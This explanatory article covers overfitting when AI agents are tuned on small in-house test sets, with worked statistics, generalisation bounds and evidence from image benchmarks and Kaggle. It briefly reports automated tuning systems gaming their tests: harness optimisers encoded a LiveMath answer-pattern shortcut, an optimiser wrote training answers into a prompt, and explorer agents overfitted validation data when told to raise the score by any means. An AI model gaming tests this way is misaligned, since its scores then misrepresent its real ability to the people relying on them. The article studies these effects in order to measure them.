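# Overfitting to small in-house evaluation sets when developing AI agents

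## How agents are tuned against a few dozen test cases

In statistics and machine learning, a system is overfitted when it fits the accidents of the data behind it so closely that it does better on those data than on new data. People who build AI agents run into a version of this without training a model. They write a few dozen test cases, run their agent on them, fix what went wrong and run the cases again, often many times. The score rises, but only part of the rise would also appear on new cases, and nobody can tell from the score how large that part is.

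### Agents, cases and trials

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools and acting on the results. A customer-support agent might read a complaint, look up the order, check the refund policy and issue the refund. The harness is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair (M, H), where M is a model with fixed weights and H is the harness. Most teams get M from a supplier, and H is the part they can change. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and found that 14 ran off-the-shelf models with no weight tuning. In the accompanying survey, 79% of deployed systems had prompts that people wrote by hand, sometimes with a language model's help, and only 9% used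 software that optimises prompts automatically.

A case is one test task with a fixed input and a rule for deciding success, and a trial is one attempt by the agent at one case. A language model's output varies from run to run, so an agent can pass a case in one trial and fail it in the next. The grader, which applies the rule, may be a person, a piece of code or a model judge (a language model that grades an agent's output, usually against written criteria). Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, warns against relying on the agent's own report of the result. A flight-booking agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the trial succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database.

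Graders make mistakes too. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the public benchmark CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The same model scored 95% after Anthropic's staff fixed faults of this kind and put it in a less restrictive harness.

Results vary between trials, so a score should state how many attempts the agent had. The usual measure, pass@1, is the chance of success on a single attempt, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent succeeds at a case with probability p and the attempts are independent, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so an agent with p = 0.75 has a pass@3 of about 98%. Anthropic's guide adds pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, which for the same agent and three attempts is 0.75³, or about 42%. A programmer who can run the tests and discard bad attempts may care about pass@k,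 but a customer who wants a refund usually gets one attempt and expects the agent to work the next time too.

For a set of cases, developers have to calculate these figures for each case and then average them. Suppose one agent succeeds half the time on every case, while another always passes half the cases and never passes the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but their pass@3 would be 87.5% and 50% respectively.

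### One round of development

In an invented example, a company has a support agent and 40 test cases that its engineers wrote from old tickets. With one trial per case, the agent passes 26 of them, or 65%. The engineers read the transcripts of the 14 failures (a transcript is the full record of a trial, including tool calls) and notice that in several of them the agent promised a refund before checking the order date. They add a line to the prompt telling the agent to look up the order first. Then they run all 40 cases again and keep the version that scores higher. They repeat this process 20 times. The best version passes 33 cases, or 82.5%, a gain of 17.5 percentage points.

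Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reports that when the company launched web search for Claude, its engineers found the model needlessly adding "2025" to its search queries and fixed this by rewriting the search tool's description. It also recommends pasting transcripts into a coding agent and letting it rewrite the tools. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, by the Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026), describes a loop in which a language model keeps changing its own system prompt until a failing test passes, while the other tests check that nothing else has broken. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* describes using model judges to choose between two versions by comparing their outputs without knowing which is which.

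Many teams are less orderly than this. Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five practitioners, one of whom had spent two months only adjusting prompts. On another team, three developers tested the system together in sessions of an hour or two, entering roughly 100 queries in all, and finalized the prompt if the answers looked right. Test sets were often lists in a shared document. Teams checked most edits by looking quickly at a handful of outputs, and did a careful human review about once a month.

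Tuning an agent this way does improve its results on the test cases used for tuning. The *Practical Guide to Evaluating and Testing Agent Skills* (2026) describes tuning a skill, a folder of instructions that an agent loads when a task requires it. The pass rate on about 20 test cases rose from 66.7% to 100%, and one rewrite of the skill's description fixed five of the seven failures. A single edit that fixed so many failures probably helped on other prompts too, but the guide gives no score on new prompts, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

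### Why 20 to 50 cases

Anthropic's January 2026 guide advises teams not to wait until they have hundreds of cases, and says that "20-50 simple tasks drawn from real failures is a great start". It explains that early in development each change tends to have a large, visible effect, which a small sample is enough to detect. It adds that more mature agents may need larger and harder sets to detect smaller effects.

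In a set of 40 cases, each case is worth 2.5 points. An edit that fixes ten cases raises the score by 25 points, which is hard to miss. But an edit that helps with one ticket in fifty will on average fix less than one case in the set, and ordinary variation between runs can easily hide the improvement.

Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 15 had no benchmark set and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. A team with forty decent cases would have been ahead of most of that sample. Four of the five teams that had built a benchmark assembled it from existing material such as logs and support tickets. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) describes a much larger benchmark, for an analytics agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. The paper reports that 200 questions make up 38.5% of a full run, which implies about 520 questions in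 total, and there were 574 past runs to analyse.

Developers disagree about when to start writing test cases. Anthropic recommends starting early because test cases become harder to write the longer a team waits. Mullen and Gunderman would wait until the agent can do routine work on its own codebase, and let developers rely on intuition until then.

Anthropic's number seems about right for getting started, but the argument for it concerns a single comparison, whether one edit helped. By the twentieth edit, the obvious faults are gone and further edits have small effects, which is when, according to the guide, a bigger set may be needed. The team has also been reading the same 40 transcripts for weeks, and much of the prompt was written in response to them.

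### Tuning, validation and held-out sets

The standard remedy is to keep some cases out of the tuning loop. *Optimizing skill descriptions*, part of the documentation for the Agent Skills format, describes a very small-scale way to do this when tuning an agent to load a skill when it should and not otherwise. The developer writes about 20 queries, runs each three times, and splits them at random, roughly 60 to 40. The developer uses failures among the first 12 to guide edits and the other eight only to score each version. After about five iterations, the developer picks the version that scored best on those eight, then writes five to ten new queries for a more rigorous check.

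Those 12 queries are the tuning set, the cases whose results guide revisions. Research papers call it the search, training or development set. The eight are a validation set, used to choose among finished versions. The fresh queries are a held-out set, which has influenced neither the revisions nor the choice of version.

How people have used a case determines which set it belongs to, regardless of the file's name. If an engineer reads a validation failure and edits the prompt in response, that case belongs to the tuning set from then on. The winning version's validation score is also an unreliable estimate of its quality, because the version was chosen for that score. With eight queries, each one is worth 12.5 points, and the best of five such scores will often be partly due to luck, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. In the support example, the company used all 40 cases both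 to tune the agent and to choose which version to keep, so it has no held-out set.

Two quantities follow from these definitions. The measured gain is the rise in score on the cases used for tuning or selection, 17.5 points for the support agent. The transfer ratio compares it with what happens on held-out cases:

transfer ratio = gain on held-out cases ÷ measured gain

Suppose the company wrote a new batch of cases, and the original agent scored 60% on it and the tuned agent 67%. The held-out gain would be 7 points and the transfer ratio 0.4. A ratio of 1 means that the whole gain carried over, and a negative ratio means that the tuning made the agent worse on new cases. Both versions have to run on the new batch, because with only the tuned agent's 67%, the company could not tell whether the tuning had failed to transfer or the new cases were harder.

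### Where a measured gain comes from

Some of the gain is usually real. Telling the agent to look up an order before promising a refund should help with any refund ticket, whether or not it is in the test set. Keeping a stray "2025" out of the search tool's queries should also help beyond the test set.

Some of the gain may come from lucky selection. The support team has 21 scores to choose from, counting the original version's, and each depends partly on chance, so choosing the highest favours good luck as well as good design. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) attributes a shortfall on held-out topics mainly to this kind of selection, made on a small sample with a noisy judge. Memorisation seems to have mattered less. The optimiser had written answers to some training questions into the prompt, but they added only 0.090 to the score even on those questions,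 while the gain on the validation set was 0.202.

Some fixes fit only the tested cases. If one of the 40 tickets is about a broken blender and someone adds a rule about blenders to the prompt, that case will pass but very little else will change. Agent Skills warns against a mild form of this, copying keywords from failed queries into a description. Ding and colleagues found a flagrant form in LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics. In 21 of the 35 tuning questions, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved, and the option saying this was the right answer every time. Three systems for automatic harness tuning each built this pattern into the harness, so the agent could score without doing the mathematics.

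The last source of gains is extra computation per task. A revised harness may call the model five times where the old one called it once, then take a vote or retry until something works. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) tested a simple version of this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They had a plain model try again, up to five times and with a little more randomness each time, whenever its code failed the example tests. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the best elaborate agent they tested, and one of the elaborate agents cost over 50 times as much. Such gains can carry over to new cases, but they come from spending more on every task, and a team may mistake them for better design.

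Ding and colleagues tried to measure these shares. They switched off every shortcut they could find in the tuned harness and counted the drop in score as overfitting. They also gave the original harness the same computing budget as the tuned one and counted the rise in score as the effect of extra computation. The remaining gain is an upper limit on real improvement, because they will have missed some shortcuts. In the 21 settings where tuning produced a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of it on average and extra computation for 14%, leaving at most about a third for real improvement. They did not measure luck separately. The significance test screens out some of it, and the rest is counted in the other shares. The averages come from automatic tuning on public benchmarks, some of which the model doing the tuning may already have encountered, so an engineer working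 by hand on private support tickets might do better or worse.

A gain that passes all of these checks can still shrink in deployment because of distribution shift, which is a difference in the mix of tasks and conditions between the test and deployment. The support company's test cases come from old tickets. If the company launches a new product line or starts taking complaints by voice, the agent will get requests unlike any in the test set. This problem is separate from overfitting, because an untuned agent would have it too, and a held-out set made from the same old tickets would not reveal it.

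## What theory says about few cases and many revisions

The support team's best version passed 33 of the 40 cases, against 26 for the original. Some of that rise would have appeared even if all 20 edits had done nothing, because the team ran the agent 20 more times and kept the highest score. We can use probability theory to estimate the effect of this kind of luck, but it is much harder to estimate the effect of writing each version in response to the results of the one before.

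### The best of 20 scores

Suppose the agent always passes 16 of the 40 cases, always fails 4, and passes each of the other 20 half the time. On average it passes 16 + 10 = 26 cases, so its true pass rate on this set is 65%. Only the 20 uncertain cases make the score vary. Each adds a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the number of passes has a variance of 5 and a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2 cases (5.6 percentage points). If the team ran the unchanged agent twice, the two results would differ by three cases or more about 43% of the time.

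Suppose the team now makes 20 edits that have no effect and runs each version once. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or about 10 points here (1.87 × 5.6). The team should therefore expect a best score of about 75%, even though the agent's true rate is still 65%. This is the simplest form of the winner's curse, and it can mislead even a careful team.

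Running every case three times and averaging the results divides the standard deviation by √3, which brings it down to 3.2 points, and the expected excess of the best score falls to about 6 points. The same arithmetic gives the excess for other numbers of versions:

| Equally good versions tried | Excess of the best score, one trial per case | Excess, three trials per case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 points | 2 points |
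| 5 | 7 points | 4 points |
| 20 | 10 points | 6 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 8 points |

The excess grows slowly with the number of versions, and halving it takes four times as many trials.

The team's actual best score was higher than 75%, at 33 passes out of 40. To reach 33 by luck alone, a version has to pass at least 17 of the 20 uncertain cases, which happens about 0.13% of the time. The chance that at least one of 20 versions does so is about 2.5%, so at least some of the edits probably did help on these 40 cases.

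The 10-point figure assumes that all the versions are equally good, so subtracting it from the 17.5-point gain does not show that the remaining 7.5 points are real. If the versions differ in quality, luck accounts for less of the winner's lead. If the noise and the versions' true pass rates are both normally distributed, with standard deviations σ and τ respectively, then on average a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the winner's lead over the average version is real. With τ and σ both at 5.6 points, the best of 20 versions should lead the average by about 15 points, and half of that lead would be real.

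The team doesn't know τ, but it probably shrinks once the obvious faults are fixed, so when one late version scores higher than the others, the difference is mostly due to luck.

### Luck in the choice of cases

The 40 cases, treated as fixed so far, are also a sample. If customers' tickets in general have the same mix of easy, hard and uncertain ones, another 40 might include 19 easy ones, or 13. This sampling variation has a standard deviation of about 5 points, and including the variation between runs gives a combined standard deviation of 7.5 points. Extra trials don't reduce the sampling variation, because they only measure more precisely how the agent does on these 40 tickets.

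Versions that behave identically share this luck. If the set happens to contain many easy tickets, all their scores rise together, and picking the highest adds no further bias. The team would overestimate its agent's pass rate, but its comparison between versions would be fair.

That changes once the versions solve different cases. For example, one edit might add a rule about late parcels and another a rule about damaged goods. Customers complain about both equally often, but the test set contains five late parcels and one damaged item, so the parcel rule will score higher however often the team reruns the set. If two equally good versions get different results on a fraction d of all tickets, the difference between their scores on n cases has a standard deviation of √(d/n), even with no variation between runs. For d = 20% and n = 40, that is 7 percentage points. A team that keeps the higher-scoring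 version is then selecting for luck in which cases were drawn as well as luck in the runs.

If the versions disagree on only 5% of tickets, the figure falls to 3.5 points. A small edit is therefore easier to judge than a rewrite, provided its effect isn't also small.

### Guarantees for a list fixed in advance

Hoeffding's inequality covers both kinds of luck at once. It assumes only that the cases are independent draws from the population of interest and that the agent version being tested does not depend on them. The cases can be of any difficulty.

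Let p be the version's true pass rate over all tickets and p̂ its score on n cases. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its mean. Applied to e^(λn(p̂ − p)), for any λ > 0, it gives

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−λnε) × E[e^(λn(p̂ − p))].

Because the cases are independent, the expectation on the right is a product of n factors, one per case. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most e^(λ²/8) when outcomes lie between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is then at most e^(nλ²/8 − λnε), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). Doubling this to cover scores that are too low as well as too high gives

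P(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

With n = 40 and a 5% chance of failure, ε comes out at about 21 points.

For several versions there is the union bound, which is just the fact that the chance of at least one of k events is no more than the sum of their chances. If the team fixes k versions before running any of them, the chance that any score is off by more than ε is at most 2k × e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

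ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)).

For 20 versions, 40 cases and δ = 5%, this is 29 points. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) starts from the same two inequalities to analyze leaderboards for machine learning competitions.

Going from one version to 20 adds only 8 points to the possible error, because k appears inside a logarithm. Most of the possible error comes from the small number of cases. Limiting it to 5 points would take 738 cases for one version and 1,337 for 20. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) gives a figure of 38,000 examples for a stricter target, measuring each of ten models to within one point with 99% confidence.

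Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative. For a single version with a pass rate near 65%, the normal approximation gives a margin of about 15 points instead of 21, which is still nearly as large as the support team's whole gain. With the union bound's margin of 29 points, a score of 82.5% guarantees only a true rate above about 53%, which is lower than the original agent's score. Even that guarantee assumes the team wrote all 20 versions before seeing any results.

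### When each version depends on earlier scores

In practice, an engineer sees a score, changes something and runs the same cases again. This is called adaptive reuse, and most later work follows the formulation that Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) gave in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. An analyst has n samples from an unknown distribution and wants to know the averages of a series of functions over the whole distribution. Each function assigns every possible sample a number between 0 and 1, and the analyst may choose each function after seeing the answers for the earlier ones. The problem is to determine how many such averages can be estimated from the n samples to within a tolerance τ.

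For an agent, a sample is a case, and a function is a version of the agent, which turns each case into a pass (1) or a fail (0). The function's average over the distribution of cases is that version's true pass rate. Developers usually report a version's average score on the test cases, which corresponds to what Dwork and colleagues call the naïve method. The number of cases needed to estimate all the versions' true pass rates accurately grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions if the developer fixes them all in advance, but it can grow in proportion to the number of versions if the developer chooses new ones based on earlier average scores.

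The union bound no longer applies because it covers only versions written in advance. Any one such version has only a small chance of scoring far above its true performance on the 40 cases. But the scores of early versions reveal information about these particular cases, and the team uses it to write the next version, so which version it tests depends on which cases it drew. A version written to suit the cases is much more likely to score well on them than one written without them.

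This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a team tries ten small edits separately and merges the six that scored above the baseline. Some of the six really help, while others scored well only because of random variation between runs or because they happened to suit the cases in the set. When the team tests the merged version on the same cases, the random variation will be different, but the edits that happened to suit those cases will still raise the score, and their gains will accumulate.

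### A vote that scores 70% by guessing

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that does the same thing on purpose. Suppose the 40 cases are yes-or-no questions, and someone who knows nothing about the answers can submit any set of answers and learn its score. A slight variant of their attack goes as follows.

The attacker fills in 20 keys by tossing a coin for every answer. A random key gets about half the answers right, with its score on average 2.5 cases above or below half. Whenever a key scores below half, the attacker swaps its yes and no answers, which puts its score the same distance above half. The 20 keys then average about 22.5 correct answers out of 40, or 56%. Finally, the attacker builds a new key by majority vote among the 20 on each case, tossing a coin to break ties.

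On any one case, each key is right with probability 0.56. The number of correct votes averages 11.3 out of 20, with a standard deviation of 2.2, and the majority is right about 71% of the time, so the final key gets about 28 of the 40 cases right. On new cases, the keys are still random guesses and the swaps contain no information about the answers, so the final key scores 50%.

Keeping the best of the 20 random keys would have scored about 65%, so voting gains only a few points over picking a winner. With 200 keys, the best single key scores about 71% and the vote scores about 96%, although the true accuracy of both is 50%.

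The reason is that each key has an edge of roughly 1/√n over guessing, where n is the number of cases. Adding up k keys multiplies the edge by k but the noise by only √k, so the vote's advantage grows like √(k/n). The best of k fixed versions gains from luck far more slowly, like √(log k/n). *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, a survey by Smith (2017), gives both rates and an example of the faster one. An analyst tests k useless features for predicting a label, discards those that are right less than half the time, and predicts by a vote of the rest. The reported success rate is 55% when k is a tenth of the number of data points and 67% when the two are equal, though the true rate is 50%. These figures are lower than the support-sized example would suggest, partly because this analyst discards the features that do worse than chance instead of reversing them.

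An attack of this type needs only one adaptive step. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) point out in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that all the submissions are independent of one another except the last, which combines them.

Adding a suitable amount of random noise to each answer can slow overfitting. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed then grows with roughly the square root of the number of questions instead of in proportion to it. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) later tightened the analysis. Dwork and colleagues also cite proofs by Hardt and Ullman and by Steinke and Ullman that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² adaptively chosen questions from n samples when the data are sufficiently high-dimensional. These results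 describe rates of growth without specifying the constants, so they can't be used to calculate how many points of overfitting to expect from 40 cases and 20 revisions.

Dividing up the cases so that each version is tested on fresh ones avoids the problem completely, but it is no use with a set this small. A team testing 20 versions would have two cases for each.

### Counting the possible final versions

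One can repair the union bound by extending it from the versions that the team tested to all the versions that the team might have tested. Hubis and colleagues do this by treating the developer as a fixed rule that turns feedback into the next version. If the feedback after each test can take m values, every version has m possible successors, and the union bound has to cover every node of the resulting tree. For ten models, a one-point tolerance, 99% confidence and feedback with five possible values, this takes 108,000 examples. That is nearly three times the 38,000 needed for models fixed in advance, but much less than the 380,000 needed to use a fresh test set each time.

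The support team's feedback is a score out of 40, which can take 41 values. By the time the team writes its twentieth edit, it has seen 20 scores, including the original's, so it might have written any of 41²⁰ versions. With that many versions and n = 40, the formula guarantees that the true pass rate lies within 99 points of the score.

The team reads the transcripts, which contain far more information than a score between 0 and 40, but even the analysis above assumes that it sees only scores. In an extreme example from Smith, two questions are enough to overfit completely. The answer to the first reveals the entire data set, and the second asks about a function that equals 1 on exactly those data points and 0 elsewhere. For an agent, the equivalent would be a prompt that lists the 40 tickets with their correct resolutions. The system by Hubis and colleagues lets developers study one set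 freely and gives its guarantee only for a second, hidden set.

It is possible to allow for the transcripts too, by counting what comes out of the tuning process instead of what goes in. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove the result in one line. Suppose that for each version fixed in advance the chance of a misleading score is at most β, and that the whole process, whatever it involves, can end in only one of 2^b versions. Then the chance that the final version's score is misleading is at most 2^b × β, since that is the sum over every version that could have come out. Combined with Hoeffding's inequality, this is the description-length bound:

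ε = √((b ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)),

where b is the number of bits needed to say which version the team ended up with. It does not matter how many revisions the team made or how closely it read the failures. A choice among 20 versions written in advance takes about 4.3 bits, which gives the 29 points from before.

For 40 cases and δ = 5%, the bound is 21 points at zero bits, 30 points at 5 bits and 50 points at 24 bits. At 110 bits it reaches 100 points and guarantees nothing. A language model's vocabulary might have 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments in which it processes text), so picking one token takes 16.6 bits and picking seven takes more than 110. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for a sentence as long as "Look up the order before promising a refund".

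Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, based an experiment on this bound. They had an AI agent, the explorer, improve machine learning models over up to several hundred rounds, with only a validation score as feedback. A second agent compressed the explorer's strategy into a prompt of at most 64 or 32 tokens. A third, fresh agent received the prompt and the training data, but not the validation data or the explorer's code. If the third agent's model does as well as the explorer's, then whatever the explorer learned from the validation set must fit into those few tokens.

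Across eight data sets, the models built from 32-token prompts came within 5% of the explorer's result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. But when the researchers gave explorers direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means, that score was more than 10% better than the held-out score at 38 of 102 checkpoints. A fresh agent with a 128-token prompt failed to reproduce the result at all 38 of those checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64.

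The bound covers only the model that the fresh agent builds from the short prompt, not the explorer's own model, although a close match between the two suggests that the explorer's strategy was simple. The validation sets were also much larger than small in-house sets, with at least 5,000 examples each. By the same formula, a 32-token prompt would need about 19,000 cases for a guarantee of 10 points. The researchers also tried telling the explorer only whether each model beat the previous best, which reveals much less. For 50 submissions with at most seven improvements and 5,000 examples, they calculate a margin of 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With 40 examples, the same calculation gives 27 and 53 points.

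### A language model as the prior

The token count is wasteful, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely. A prompt that says "Check the order date" gets the same allowance as a random jumble of the same length, though no engineer would write the jumble. Bounds of a type called PAC-Bayes correct this by giving plausible prompts a larger share of the failure probability. Before anyone looks at the cases, a probability distribution P (the prior) assigns each possible prompt h a probability P(h), and h then gets the share δ × P(h) instead of an equal one. Running the same argument again, for errors in one direction only, gives for a single chosen prompt

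true error ≤ measured error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

A language model can supply P, since it assigns a probability to any text. Akinwande and colleagues applied this idea to prompts in 2023 and got bounds within a few points of the true error, but they used thousands of examples. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tested it with about as many examples as people use to tune prompts in practice. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to label online comments as hate speech or not. They ran an automatic prompt optimiser for 200 steps to minimise the bound instead of the measured error. They also gave the language model that supplied P a short description of the task, so that it would assign a higher probability to sensible prompts for hate-speech detection.

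The best result came from the prompt "Is this hate speech?". Given the task description, the model assigned this prompt a log-probability of −17.4, or about one in 37 million. Its measured error was 13.1% on about 160 examples, and the bound guaranteed with 90% confidence that its true error was below 46.8%. On separate test data, its error was 11.2%. Optimising only for accuracy produced a much longer prompt that listed race, religion and other characteristics, with a log-probability of −83.3. That prompt had the lowest error on the tuning examples, 8.7%, but its error on the test data was 14.1% and its bound was above 100%.

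The shorter prompt's better test result fits the theory, but the confidence intervals of all the test errors overlap. Madras and colleagues say that the bound is not low enough to be useful. Their achievement was getting it below 50% with so few examples, when most such bounds exceed 100% and therefore rule out no error rate.

They used a different formula, which works best when the measured error is near zero. For the prompt "Is this hate speech?", the simpler formula above would guarantee an error of at most 38% with 160 examples and 63% with 40, the latter worse than the 50% expected from a coin flip. To get a two-sided margin of 30 points from 40 cases at 95% confidence, the prior would have to give the final prompt a probability of about 3% before anyone saw a case. Hardly any real prompt is that predictable. A support agent's harness also includes tool descriptions and code, and the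 prior would have to cover those too if the team changed them during tuning.

The prior must also be independent of the cases that produce the score. If someone writes the task description after studying the 40 tickets, the guarantee no longer holds. Bertran and colleagues raise a related worry that a language model may have seen the evaluation data in training. It could then bring in information about the cases that a count of prompt tokens leaves out.

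### Worst cases and ordinary developers

The support team's score could be wrong by far less than the 99-point margin, because the upper bounds hold for every possible developer, including one who is trying to cheat. The majority-vote attack shows that such a developer could inflate the score a lot, but neither the bounds nor the attack predicts how much a team's own habits will distort its score. Heavily reused public benchmarks have shown much less overfitting than the worst case would suggest, and theorists have tried to explain why.

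One reason may be that developers use less of the feedback than they receive. Blum and Hardt's Ladder leaderboard releases a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best, and its worst-case error grows far more slowly with the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts effectively follow the same rule when they use a test set only to check whether their latest attempt is well above the previous best. For the support team, this would apply to choosing which version to keep, but not to writing the next one.

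Another possible reason is that real versions resemble one another. Bertran and colleagues cite *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), which proves better bounds for models that mostly agree in their predictions. The √(d/n) calculation shows the same effect on a small scale: when two versions agree on nearly every ticket, a lucky draw is unlikely to separate their scores by much.

Feldman and colleagues add that blind guessing becomes harder when each question has more possible answers, because the number of scores an attacker needs for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of answers. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later showed how much overfitting is possible for any number of answers. Feldman and colleagues' best attack on ImageNet, a benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 categories,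 gained about 3 percentage points from 5,000 scores. They think a well-meaning practitioner is unlikely to carry out such an attack by accident.

The support team's engineers open the transcript of a failed case, see what the agent should have done and write that into the prompt. The agent has to find an order, check a policy and issue the right refund, so each case has many more than two possible outcomes. That would make it hard to overfit by blind guessing, but it doesn't prevent overfitting when the engineers can read the right answer.

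This also limits how much Bertran and colleagues' results can reassure the team. Their explorers showed no overfitting when they saw only scores, but overfitted badly when they could see the examples and were told to raise the score by any means. The experiment changed both conditions together, along with the size of some validation sets, so it can't separate the effect of seeing the examples from that of the instruction. An engineer reading 40 transcripts is somewhere between the two cases, because they can see the examples but are usually trying to build an agent that works.

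Only the winner's curse calculation comes close to a forecast for the support team. It attributes about 10 points of the gain to luck in the runs if the 20 versions were equally good, and less if they were not. None of the theorems predicts how much more of the gain comes from fitting the 40 tickets themselves. To find out, the team would have to run the original and final versions on tickets that nobody had used.

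## Why large reused test sets have mostly held up

By the late 2010s, researchers had spent years tuning image classifiers against the same public test images. Tests on new images gave lower scores, but the improvements from one model to the next carried over. Under the worst-case theory, so much reuse could have made the reported scores nearly meaningless.

### Rebuilding two image benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs, to compare classifiers for almost a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They took the images from the original sources, repeated the original labelling procedure as closely as they could, and ran old and new models on both the original and new test sets.

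All the models scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop equaled about five years of progress.

| Benchmark and model | Original test set | New test set | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, a method older than neural networks for this task | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
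| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Accuracy gains were at least as large on the new test images as on the original ones. Between the two CIFAR-10 models in the table, accuracy rose by 12.8 points on the original images and 22.4 on the new ones, a transfer ratio of 1.75. For the two ImageNet models, the ratio is 1.07. Lines fitted through all the models have slopes of 1.69 for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet, and the rankings barely changed. If researchers had mostly been fitting quirks of the original images, later models would have improved on those images but made little progress on the new ones.

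The ratios above 1 probably come from the new images being harder. A model that gets 98% right makes few mistakes, so a harder test lowers its score by fewer points than it lowers a weaker model's. Recht and colleagues allow for this by converting accuracies to positions on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. On that scale both CIFAR-10 models in the table drop by 0.45, as expected if the gain carried over in full and the new images were harder for both. On ImageNet the best model drops slightly more than AlexNet (0.36 against 0.31), which could be due to a little overfitting or to a different spread of difficulty among the new images.

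Recht and colleagues split the fall in absolute scores into sampling error, a difference between the old and new images, and overfitting to the old ones. With 10,000 images, sampling error accounts for about a point at most. To see how much the choice of images affects scores, they asked crowd workers which candidate photographs showed a given object, and built three ImageNet test sets from the answers. In the set closest to the original, 73% of workers had selected each image on average, and models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original. In another set, the average was 93%, and models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original. The researchers had checked the labels in both sets, so the 14-point difference between them came just from choosing clearer photographs.

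This doesn't rule out overfitting that lowers every model's score by the same number of points. Arora and Zhang (2021) point out in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that methods older than ImageNet lost about as much as later ones, even though nobody could have tuned them to it. One of these older methods fell from 35.1% to 24.1%. Harder images therefore seem to explain most of the drop.

### Kaggle's public and private scores

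Machine learning competitions on the website Kaggle avoid most of this ambiguity. Competitors submit predictions for a whole test set without knowing which examples count toward the public score and which toward the private score. They see only their public score during the competition, and the private score decides the winner. If Kaggle split the examples at random, public scores that are systematically higher than private scores are a sign of overfitting.

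Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In 29 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between the two scores was within about two points, and either score was equally likely to be higher. They also examined the top 10% of submissions by public score, which should be the most overfitted. In a speech recognition competition with 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public examples, these did slightly better on the private part. In an insurance competition with a similar number of submissions, they did about one point worse.

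A stricter test did find some overfitting. In many competitions, the gaps were larger than a random split of the data would explain, especially among the top submissions. But with test sets of 100,000 examples or more, a statistical test can detect differences too small to matter.

Competitors can overfit a public leaderboard if they set out to. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a particle physics competition in which one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. Its public score peaked sharply at certain settings, but its private score did not.

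The five accuracy competitions with larger gaps are more relevant to a team with 40 cases. Two had public and private parts that differed systematically. The other three had small test sets, with 90, 209 and 400 public examples. Roelofs and colleagues treat all five as outliers, partly because the gap narrowed among the very best submissions. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

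That is fair for a study of typical competitions, but the reassuring result leaves out the test sets most like an agent team's. The small competitions also don't show that tuning was harmful. With 90 public and 210 private examples and accuracy around 80%, the random split alone produces a difference between public and private accuracy with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Averaging over a thousand submissions doesn't remove it, because they all share the same split. The appendix also lists a competition with only 50 public examples and 1,770 submissions that was not among the five outliers.

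### Overtuning

Cawley and Talbot warned in 2010 that choosing models by a noisy validation score could cause serious overfitting. In their experiments on synthetic data, validation performance kept improving while test performance got worse. They argued that this effect could be as large as the differences between learning algorithms that researchers were trying to measure. Their evidence from real data was more limited.

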